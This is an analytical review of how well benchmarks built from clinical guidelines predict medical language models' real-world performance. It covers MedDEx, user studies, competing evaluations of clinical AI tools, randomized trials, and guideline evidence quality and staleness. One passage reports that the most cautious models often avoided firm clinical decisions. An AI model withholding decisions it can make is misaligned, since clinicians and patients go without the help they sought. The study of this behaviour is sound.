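Benchmark designers have begun to build open-book tests on purpose. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEGA-CDP, with 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. The model receives the guideline and has to write out each step of the decision as well as the conclusion. Since every model has the same text, differences in what they memorised should matter little. Scores should depend mostly on how well a model reads the patient's record and applies the rules, and it can fail at either.

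### Letting a program apply the rules

In October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, separated those two abilities. Their system, MedDEx, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with the facts that the guideline depends on, such as whether a tumour has a certain mutation.
2. An ordinary program calculates anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of the cancer, and follows the guideline's branches to a decision.
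3. The language model writes the treatment plan within that decision.

Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, turned the guidelines into code. The researchers checked the code against the source documents and froze it before testing. They used only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for steps 1 and 3, and compared MedDEx with the same models without the code.

On 7,458 cases from MEGA-CDP, a single Qwen3-8B model reached the right conclusion 83.2% of the time, and a single Llama 3.1 8B model did so 74.3% of the time. With the program, accuracy rose to 96.3% and 92.2%. The comparison favours the program, because Lu and colleagues built its rules from the same decision trees that define the correct answers. But the models also had the guideline, so it is notable that they strayed from it so often.

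The program hardly helped Qwen3-8B on MedGUIDE, raising its accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that several answer options can remain after the program has followed the guideline, which fits the overlapping options in MedGUIDE's questions. Some of the roughly 30% of answers marked wrong may therefore be due to faults in the test rather than in the models.

The third benchmark, LungCURE, has the records of 1,000 real lung cancer patients in Chinese and English. A model must determine the cancer's stage and recommend treatment, and its answer is compared with the plan the patient's doctor wrote. One patient had a 1.8 cm tumour that surgeons had removed, cancer in one nearby lymph node and a mutation in a gene called EGFR. The doctor prescribed osimertinib, a drug aimed at that mutation, for at least three years. MedDEx recommended the same. A second system missed the affected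 lymph node, and so got the stage wrong, but still chose osimertinib. A third system, in which several copies of a model play specialists and confer, did not establish whether the patient was being treated before or after surgery, and offered chemotherapy or any drug aimed at the mutation.

MedDEx got the exact stage right more often than any other method, but only in 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. Its plans agreed with the doctors' plans better than the other methods' plans did in five of six comparisons, with scores between 42 and 60 out of 100 when it had to start from the record. These numbers are hard to interpret because doctors can have good reasons to depart from a guideline. For that reason, CancerGUIDE does not use patients' actual treatment as the reference.

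Lu and colleagues then tested the use of the guideline separately. They gave a model the correct stage and the patient facts in the same form that the program used, and asked which of nine treatment situations in the guideline applied. They added more help at each step.

| What the model received or did | Exact situation | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
| List of the nine situations | 38.3% | 54.4% |
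| Also the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Also reasoned step by step | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Also had nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Also took a vote over five attempts | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| The program, with the same facts | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the model find the right broad group but did not improve its exact choice. The worked examples then made the exact choice much worse. Nearly all of the decline was among patients whose cancer had spread, for whom accuracy fell from 52.1% to 11.0%. The model probably confused similar situations, such as a first and a later treatment for the same advanced cancer. For patients whose cancer had not spread, accuracy with the plain list was already 69.4%, close to the program's 73.5%.

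More elaborate reasoning also failed to help on MEGA-CDP. With Qwen3-8B, the system of conferring specialists made about 20 model calls per case and was right 77.2% of the time, while a single call to the same model was right 83.2% of the time.

This is the best evidence of a gap between knowing a guideline and using it, because the model was given the rules and the facts and still chose wrongly. The evidence covers only small models. The program's 79.9% doesn't measure correctness, because the reference situations came from a keyword search of the doctors' plans. The program also depended on the form. When Lu and colleagues had it work from a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, it matched the doctors' situation in 24.7% of cases instead of 67.0%.

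Larger models seem less likely to mention the right next step in their reasoning and then leave it out of their final decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) counted the cancer cases in which this happened. The share was between 3.1% and 9.1%, depending on the model. This narrow definition excludes cases where the model never mentioned the right step. Rates were highest for the most cautious models, which often avoided a firm decision. Some of what a benchmark records as a failure to apply a guideline may therefore reflect this caution, which might not bother a doctor who can order another test or ask a colleague.

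## Do guideline-based scores predict how a system performs in real care?

A hospital can use a guideline-based score to predict what would happen on its own wards only if the system follows guidelines with real patients about as well as it does on written items, and patients do better when their care follows guidelines. Researchers have tested models on real records and with real users far more often than they have measured what happens to patients.

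### From exams to hospital records

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of guideline adherence using real patients' records. It covered 2,400 people who had gone to an emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or an inflamed pouch in the colon (diverticulitis). The model started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans, then give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The researchers compared these choices with the published guidelines for each disease.

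All the guidelines call for a physical examination, preferably as the first step. The model Llama 2 Chat asked for one in 98% of cases, but WizardLM did so in only 64%. No model consistently ordered every kind of blood test the guidelines require. The models usually recommended removing an inflamed appendix but often left out the antibiotics, and they rarely recommended surgery for a perforated colon. Even when given a test result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognized only about a quarter of the low values as low.

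Doctors also diagnosed more accurately than the models, by 16 to 25 percentage points on a sample of 80 patients, even when the models received all the information at once. On the full set of patients, the accuracy of the three models that could do the whole task fell by another 11 to 13 points when they had to ask for the information themselves.

These figures are out of date. Hager and colleagues tested open models built on Llama 2, which was released in 2023, because the terms of use for the patient data ruled out sending it to OpenAI or Google. The results still matter because Llama 2 and some of its medical versions had matched ChatGPT on licensing exams, yet their exam scores did not predict these failures.

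Newer models also do much worse on clinical text than on exams. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the Mass General Brigham hospital system, uses health records, case reports and consultations in nine languages. Its designers tested 95 models, and the best scored 44.8%, compared with as much as 92% on medical exams (*Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care*, Medical Economics, 2026). But the tasks include assigning billing codes and extracting facts from notes, which licensing exams barely cover, so some of the gap comes from testing different skills rather than from models applying the same skills less well to messier text.

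The best-known summary of the gap between exam scores and practice is *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks from Hallym University. It reports that leading models score 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on practice tests. Exam scores may be misleading proxies for clinical readiness, as the reviewers conclude, but subtracting one range from the other does not measure how much ability a model loses in practice. One of the practice figures, 60% on HealthBench, is the share of rubric points earned, and doctors don't earn all the points on such rubrics either. The review also cites a study that makes a better comparison because its tasks are more similar. In that study, models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a written summary and 62.7% when they had to get the facts through a conversation with the patient.

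### When people use the model

Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested models with members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), written with Payne and colleagues. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

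The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations. They randomly assigned each person either to consult one of three models or to a control group, which could use whatever they would use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

Working alone from the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at identifying a condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

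Information went missing in both directions. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models then named a relevant condition less often than they had alone:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

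Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation with participants. Chance could explain its lead, since the margins of error in the second row are about six points. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, many participants left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants were barely able to pick out the relevant ones, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were relevant.

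Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions with its users' performance on the matching scenarios, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and had low success rates on different scenarios.

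The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The researchers did not test any guideline-based benchmark, but most guideline-based items supply the facts that real users leave out, as MedQA's questions do. The result with simulated patients is also a reason for caution about benchmarks built on generated conversations, such as CPGBench.

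### How much of the gap can a better benchmark close?

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this experiment to identify why accuracy fell. They argue that a benchmark predicts real performance only if certain assumptions hold, and that designers rarely state them. Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as that users supply all the relevant facts in one message. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as that users act on the advice.

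They started from the 95% that the models achieved alone and relaxed one assumption at a time:

1. With questions in patients' own words instead of the doctors' text, accuracy fell to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
2. With a conversation of several turns instead of a single message, it fell to 64%, a loss of 19 points.
3. With the participant's final answer counted instead of the model's, it fell to 34%, a loss of 30 points.

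By this account, a benchmark with realistic conversations could reveal about half of the gap. Finding the rest requires experiments with people, because transcripts don't show whether a patient believes the advice.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that each step's share depends on the order of the steps and that the numbers come from a single study. The last 30 points are a remainder, and human behaviour doesn't explain all of them. The models also buried relevant conditions among irrelevant ones, which a benchmark could detect. A rubric that awards a point for mentioning meningitis gives the same point to a reply that also mentions four wrong conditions. A stricter rubric would have caught part of the problem before the study recruited participants.

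Raman and colleagues propose a short form that designers fill in once per benchmark. It covers who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether there is more than one turn, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital then checks each answer against its own plans. For CPGBench, the form would record that a language model wrote the conversations and that the score depends only on the system's single reply. A hospital where doctors read the advice and then decide for themselves would see that the benchmark leaves out the doctors' decision. Nobody has yet shown that such forms change what hospitals do.

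Kaul and Khurshid take a harder line in their position paper. They accept benchmarks for developing methods and picking promising models, but not as a reason to put a model into use. Many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, they argue, while some with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, in which researchers follow a system as clinicians use it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) more mildly recommends treating each benchmark as a diagnostic instrument, choosing it to suit the intended use and reporting separate scores for separate abilities.

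People usually defend benchmarks as the easiest way to compare models. The Hallym reviewers point out that benchmarks are standardized and reproducible and need few people to run. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of people who use AI benchmarks in their work, participants valued them as a first indicator of whether a new method beats an old one. One participant had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark, and the idea made another nervous.

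This defence is right about cost, though tests with users can be cheap too. Bean, Payne and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, not counting staff and software. The defence is weaker in assuming that a benchmark still ranks models correctly even if it is a poor guide to their absolute performance. In the experiment that matched MedQA questions with hospital records, the benchmark ranked the models incorrectly.

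### Two studies, two winners

The difficulty of ranking medical AI systems led to a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Doctors can choose between general models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, and products made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which look up medical sources before answering. On June 12, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

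The journal also published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*, which shows how much the study changed. Vishwanath and colleagues first used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. One referee objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the best-scoring systems. General models might also have seen both sets of questions in training. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical products by hand in a web browser but reached the general models through a programming interface, so the two groups ran under different conditions.

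In response, they replaced the single grader with a panel of three models, all of which were also being tested. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians scored each answer. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher, but they agreed only weakly on individual answers. OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

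Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, and asked which was better. Each system's score was its share of wins minus its share of losses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

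| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Specialty matched to the question | Not known | Yes |
| What they judged | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Highest scores | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed best. Doctors may ask different tools different questions, and each tool may be better suited to the questions it usually gets.

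HealthBench allows a sharper comparison because both teams used questions from it. The general models won when a panel of models applied HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, but OpenEvidence won by 14.1 points on accuracy when physicians compared pairs of answers. The reference had changed from a list of required points to a specialist's preference. That may not account for the whole reversal, because the model versions and the way the researchers reached OpenEvidence had also changed, among other things. The use of models as judges probably doesn't explain it. Feng and colleagues had three language models repeat the physicians' comparisons, and the models generally picked the same winner, though they ranked the other systems differently.

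Neither result is safe to rely on. OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part, but only 1.2% finished it. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those without one. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the first study, alleging that the researchers had sought access to its system for a competing product and had not disclosed this. The researchers stand by their results and their disclosures.

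UpToDate complained that the first study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The second study didn't either, since it recorded which answers were preferred without checking them against evidence. A guideline-based reference would not have settled the matter, because OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports in Med Evidence Bench but seventh on the short written cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

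### Does following guidelines help patients?

Guideline panels base their strongest recommendations on trials in which patients did better, which is good reason to expect that following those recommendations helps. This is hard to show by comparing patients whose doctors followed a guideline with patients whose doctors did not, because doctors often depart from guidelines for people who are too frail for the standard treatment and would do worse anyway. Randomized trials of systems that give guideline-based advice avoid this problem.

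The most encouraging result comes from stroke care in China. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 77 hospitals to use an AI system or continue as usual, and enrolled 21,603 patients with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The system analysed brain scans, suggested the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment based on guidelines (*Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*). Three months later, fewer patients in the hospitals with the system had suffered another stroke or a heart attack, or had died of vascular disease.

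Hospitals with the system also did better at giving patients evidence-based treatment, according to the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II Data Summary from ISC24*. The researchers assessed this with eight measures at the start of the hospital stay and five at discharge, as NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports. The randomized trial therefore found better adherence alongside better outcomes, as one would expect if adherence helps. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the guideline advice from that of the scan analysis, and the staff knew which hospitals had the system. The system was also specialised for stroke, unlike the general language models that most benchmarks test.

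Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult in ordinary primary care. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the record as the clinician fills it in and warns of possible mistakes, with instructions meant to keep its advice in line with Kenyan national guidelines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), a first study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, and the study was not a randomized trial of patient outcomes.

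Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with the tool and 51 others to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients over three months in 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

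Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients with the tool but only 401 of those without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the estimated odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the plausible range, 0.55 to 1.08, includes no effect. The tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

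Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Yet there was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. One possible explanation is that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave. If so, the smaller number of errors in the first study might partly reflect better notes. Another possible explanation is that most of the patients had infections, many of which clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does.

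Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A benchmark that scored only the alerts would have rated the tool highly without measuring whether clinicians followed its advice.

The figures for high blood pressure show how a recommended treatment can fail to reach patients. Across both groups, 285 people received a new diagnosis, and 59 of them, about a fifth, started treatment. Suppose a drug would prevent 50 strokes if 1,000 high-risk people took it. If only a fifth of them took it, it would prevent about 10, however well the system knew the guideline. Some of the delay may have been correct, since a clinician might reasonably have wanted another reading before starting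 a drug.

In another study too, care looked better to experts without improving for patients. Raman and colleagues describe this 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers used a language model to reconsider their tests and diagnoses. Reviewers preferred the notes written with its help, but the workers became no better at ordering tests, such as those for malaria, for the patients who needed them.

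Each of these trials tested a single system, so none can show whether a system with a higher benchmark score would have done more good. Testing that directly would take many patients. If treatment failed in 2.0% of patients with one system and 1.5% with another, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized clinicians instead of patients. If the better system cut failures only to 1.9%, the trial would need about 300,000 per group. The Kenyan trial took three months to enroll fewer than 10,000 patients, and its results appeared almost a year later, after OpenAI had released several newer models.

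## What happens when the guideline is weak, outdated or wrong?

A benchmark built from guidelines counts a panel's recommendation as the correct answer. Some recommendations rest mostly on the panel's opinion, and others were sound until a later trial contradicted them. A system that departs from such a recommendation loses points even if its advice is better.

### How much evidence stands behind a recommendation

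Cardiology guidelines should have relatively strong evidence behind them, because the field has more large trials than most specialties. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association label the evidence behind each recommendation in their joint guidelines as level A (usually several randomized trials), B (a single trial or observational studies) or C (mainly expert opinion). The European Society of Cardiology uses nearly the same scale. These levels are cruder than GRADE ratings because they mostly record what kind of studies exist.

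Three teams have counted these labels. *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, 2009) covered the American guidelines in force in 2008. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) repeated the count a decade later and added the European guidelines. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covered American and European guidelines published between 2013 and 2024.

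| Count | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues, US | 16 | 2,711 | 11.6% | 46.0% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, US | 26 | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, Europe | 25 | 3,399 | 14.2% | 54.8% |
| Gomes and colleagues, both | 76 | 10,923 | 14.1% | 46.0% |

The share at level A has barely changed in 15 years. When Fanaroff and colleagues compared guidelines with their earlier versions, the median share had fallen slightly in both regions. The share also differs widely between topics. In the American guideline on heart valve disease that Tricoci and colleagues examined, only one of the 320 recommendations was at level A, and 71% were at level C.

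Counting only strong recommendations, which tell doctors they should or should not do something, does not solve the problem. Fanaroff and colleagues found that 38% of the American ones and 50% of the European ones rested on expert opinion alone.

Level C advice can still be good, as the example of adrenaline for severe allergic reactions showed. Doctors have to treat patients whether or not anyone has run a trial, which Tricoci and colleagues give as the main argument for comprehensive guidelines. The US Preventive Services Task Force instead avoids making recommendations that evidence does not support. A benchmark built only from its recommendations would cover less of medicine but have better-supported answers.

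The way panels gather evidence is also a weak point. Gomes and colleagues scored the guidelines for rigour with AGREE II, a standard appraisal tool that has eight items on rigour, each worth 1 to 7 points. The average was 29 out of 56. The panels for 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not report a systematic literature search, so strictly speaking those documents may not count as clinical practice guidelines. The filter that removed consensus statements from CPGBench would probably let them through, because they are labelled as guidelines.

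Evidence for cancer care is even thinner. The NCCN, an alliance of American cancer centers, puts a recommendation in category 1 when there is high-level evidence and the panel agrees uniformly. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* reports that 6% of the NCCN's treatment recommendations for ten common cancers were in category 1 in 2010, and only 7% in 2019. For pancreatic cancer, the share was 8% (12 of 153), according to *Levels of Evidence Supporting United States Guidelines in Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Treatment*.

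Even a category 1 recommendation can rest on a trial that made a new drug look good by comparing it with a treatment doctors no longer consider the best. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* found no significant difference in how often the NCCN gave category 1 to drugs tested against an appropriate comparator and to drugs tested against an inappropriate one. MedGUIDE, GAPS and CancerGUIDE all take their answers from NCCN guidelines, so most of those answers probably rest on evidence below the top category.

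### What equal weighting does to a score

CPGBench gives one point for each recommendation a system follows, whatever evidence supports it. The 319 guideline questions in Med Evidence Bench also count equally. Suppose a designer samples 1,000 cardiology recommendations in the proportions that Gomes and colleagues found, and two invented systems take the test:

| Level of evidence | Share of items | System 1 follows | System 2 follows |
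|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 39.9% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 46.0% | 40% | 60% |
| Total score | | 59% | 64% |

System 2 scores five points higher than System 1, although it follows only six in ten of the best-supported recommendations and System 1 follows nine in ten. Nearly half of the total score measures agreement with expert opinion. A hospital might reasonably prefer System 1, because that system lost points on level C items, where competent doctors are most likely to disagree.

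The simplest remedy is to report the score separately for each level of evidence. Tan and colleagues already recorded these levels for CPGBench, so anyone could split the results this way after matching up the different panels' scales. But assigning a level takes some judgement. On 17 topics that both the European and American cardiology bodies covered, Fanaroff and colleagues found that 13.3% of the European recommendations were at level A, compared with 7.5% of the American ones, though the panels drew on similar evidence.

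### How fast recommendations expire

Researchers have measured how long recommendations last by repeating a guideline panel's literature search years later. In one such study, researchers randomly sampled 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They counted a recommendation as out of date from the day a journal published the first study that could trigger a change. After three years, 81.3% were still valid.

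For a benchmark with 1,000 items, each based on a different recommendation, the number of stale items after three years would be 1,000 × (1 − 0.813) = 187. The other years follow in the same way:

| Years since the panel's literature search | Recommendations still valid | Stale items out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 80 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 143 |
| 3 | 81.3% | 187 |
| 4 | 77.8% | 222 |

The sample was small, so the true figure after three years could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 260. The figure may also be worse in fast-moving fields such as cancer than in the four topics studied.

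A guideline starts to go out of date when the panel searches the literature, which may be a year or more before publication. A benchmark can therefore contain outdated items on the day of its release. If equal numbers of its 1,000 items came from searches that ended one, two, three and four years before the release, about 158 would already be out of date.

A stale item may still have the right answer, though. Of the 69 new studies that could have triggered an update, 46 changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. Only one of the 113 recommendations, on drug treatment for depression, changed direction. At that rate, about nine items in 1,000 would have the opposite answer, but an estimate based on one case is so uncertain that the true number could be close to 50. The other stale items might need a new threshold, an additional drug or more cautious wording. Some might need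 no change, because the experts and the methodologist who judged the new studies agreed poorly on which ones mattered.

Guidelines often go out of date before panels revise them. *Median life span of a cohort* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2014) found that guidelines from NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service, had a median life of about five years. But *Updated recommendations*, which examined nine guidelines that NICE had revised, found a median of 7.2 years between versions. The two samples differ, so the gap of roughly two years is only indicative. During such a gap, a benchmark designer cannot detect an outdated item by checking that it comes from the current edition.

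### When the right answer becomes the wrong one

Guidelines change most sharply when a panel withdraws its own advice. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared successive versions of guidelines on 129 topics. They found 11 reversals, which they defined as cases where a society turned against a practice it had recommended and put nothing in its place. The society cited no new evidence for one of them.

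Two medical societies have reversed their advice on pentoxifylline, a drug used for severe alcoholic hepatitis, which is a dangerous inflammation of the liver caused by heavy drinking. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering the drug because patients who took it in one randomized trial were less likely to die than those who took a placebo. In its 2018 guideline the college concluded that the evidence did not support the drug. It cited nine randomized trials in which pentoxifylline did not improve short-term survival, and two meta-analyses, one of which found no survival benefit and the other a short-term benefit based on low-quality evidence. The European liver society recommended the drug in 2012 and withdrew the recommendation in 2018.

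Suppose a designer used the 2010 guideline to write an item about a man with severe alcoholic hepatitis, with "consider pentoxifylline" as the reference answer. A model that knew the later trials and advised against the drug would lose the point, while a model that had learned only the old advice would earn it. The results would show the better-informed model as failing to follow the guideline. If nine items in 1,000 were like this, that model could lose up to 0.9 percentage points, which would matter only when scores are close, as they often are among leading models.

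If the item were corrected to say that doctors should not use pentoxifylline, it would test very little. Under CPGBench's lenient grading, a reply that doesn't suggest the drug would pass, even if the model's training data never mentioned it. To make the item useful again, the designer would need to have the patient ask for pentoxifylline.

Reversals of medical practice are more common than withdrawn recommendations. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found that in 396 of 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%, an established practice turned out to be no better than a simpler or older one. Excluding the 1,373 trials of new practices, the share is 24%. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals, were inconclusive on 109, and did not exist for the other 78. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional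 analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found another 64 in cancer journals.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many recommendations are wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody doubts. But some of the practices did come from guidelines. National stroke guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots occurred in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1%. A benchmark written from those guidelines before the trial would have rewarded systems for recommending a treatment that harmed some patients and had no measurable benefit.

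### Panels with financial interests

Many people who write guidelines receive money from companies whose products they judge. In one analysis of NCCN guidelines, 87.1% of the authors had received payments from industry. The researchers found no association between how common payments were among a guideline's authors and how many of its recommendations rested on weak evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but they did not examine whether payments lead panels to prefer one company's drug to an equally good rival, or to make recommendations stronger than the evidence warrants.

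AGREE II has a separate domain for editorial independence. One item covers whether the funder's views influenced the guideline, and the other covers whether the panel recorded and addressed its members' competing interests. Appraisers score each domain separately, so a guideline can score well on rigour and badly on independence. Gomes and colleagues scored only rigour, so their results don't indicate whether money influenced the cardiology panels.

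A guideline's independence score depends mostly on what its panel discloses. *Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction management*, a review of guidelines on one form of heart failure, notes whether each guideline declares editorial independence and includes a statement about members' conflicts of interest. An appraiser can check both in a few minutes, but it is much harder to establish whether a payment changed a vote. A panel that openly lists dozens of payments could get a better score than one that had few and did not mention them.

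Any bias that remains in a guideline passes into the benchmark. Med Evidence Bench's rule against physicians with conflicts of interest, for example, cannot remove bias already present in the source guideline. Designers could store each guideline's independence score with its items and check whether model rankings change when they leave out items from guidelines with low scores. Items that name a single branded drug need the most careful checking, because a system earns the point only by recommending that product.

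### Tracking versions and rebuilding items

When a guideline is revised, the source records in Med Evidence Bench let its designers find and re-audit only the affected criteria, though Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this. They built the benchmark from the latest valid version of each document, unless they could justify an earlier one and confirm that the differences did not change the criterion.

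If each of the benchmark's 1,536 items depended on one recommendation, and these recommendations expired at the rate in the Spanish figures, roughly 290 items would need another look after three years. A team of physicians could manage that, and it would be far less work than rewriting the whole test.

Version tracking, however, flags an item only after a panel changes its guideline. It would not have flagged an item based on the 2010 advice about pentoxifylline until 2018, no matter how many trials had appeared in between. To catch such items earlier, designers would have to monitor the research itself, which takes a lot of work. The Spanish exercise took 43 people about 1,171 hours, or roughly ten hours for each sampled recommendation.

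Designers could instead rely on panels that do this monitoring for them. The panel behind a "living" guideline continuously watches for new evidence and revises individual recommendations when needed. NICE has maintained its Covid-19 guidance this way since March 2020, as McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. A benchmark based on living guidelines would need frequent small updates, but each change would come with a date and a reason.

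Software could also regenerate items whenever a guideline changes. The CPGBench pipeline, for example, is largely automated and could be run on each new edition at little cost. Published tests of such a rebuild are hard to find. New items would bring new mistakes, like the questionable content that clinicians found in many of the CPGBench conversations. Scores from the old and new versions would also not be comparable, since the new items might be easier or harder.

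Exam boards keep scores comparable from year to year by repeating some questions and using them to put the scores on a common scale. A benchmark designer could similarly keep every item whose recommendation still stands, replace only the others, and run earlier models on the new version. Models can't be rerun once a company withdraws them, so researchers should save their original answers, which can at least be graded again when a reference answer changes.

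An easier option is to ask what the guideline recommended in a given year, such as 2021, so that the answer never goes out of date. But the item then tests whether a model remembers old recommendations, not whether it knows the current ones that patients need.

### Language models as checkers

Language models could help monitor guidelines by detecting when one needs an update or by finding errors in it. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, May (2026) reports tests of both on Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the blood and cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries.

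For the first test, the team used a 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. A panel was revising it, and the drafts were confidential. In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 version to two models that could search the web, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and asked what should change. The panel published its revision in October, so the models could not have looked up the answer.

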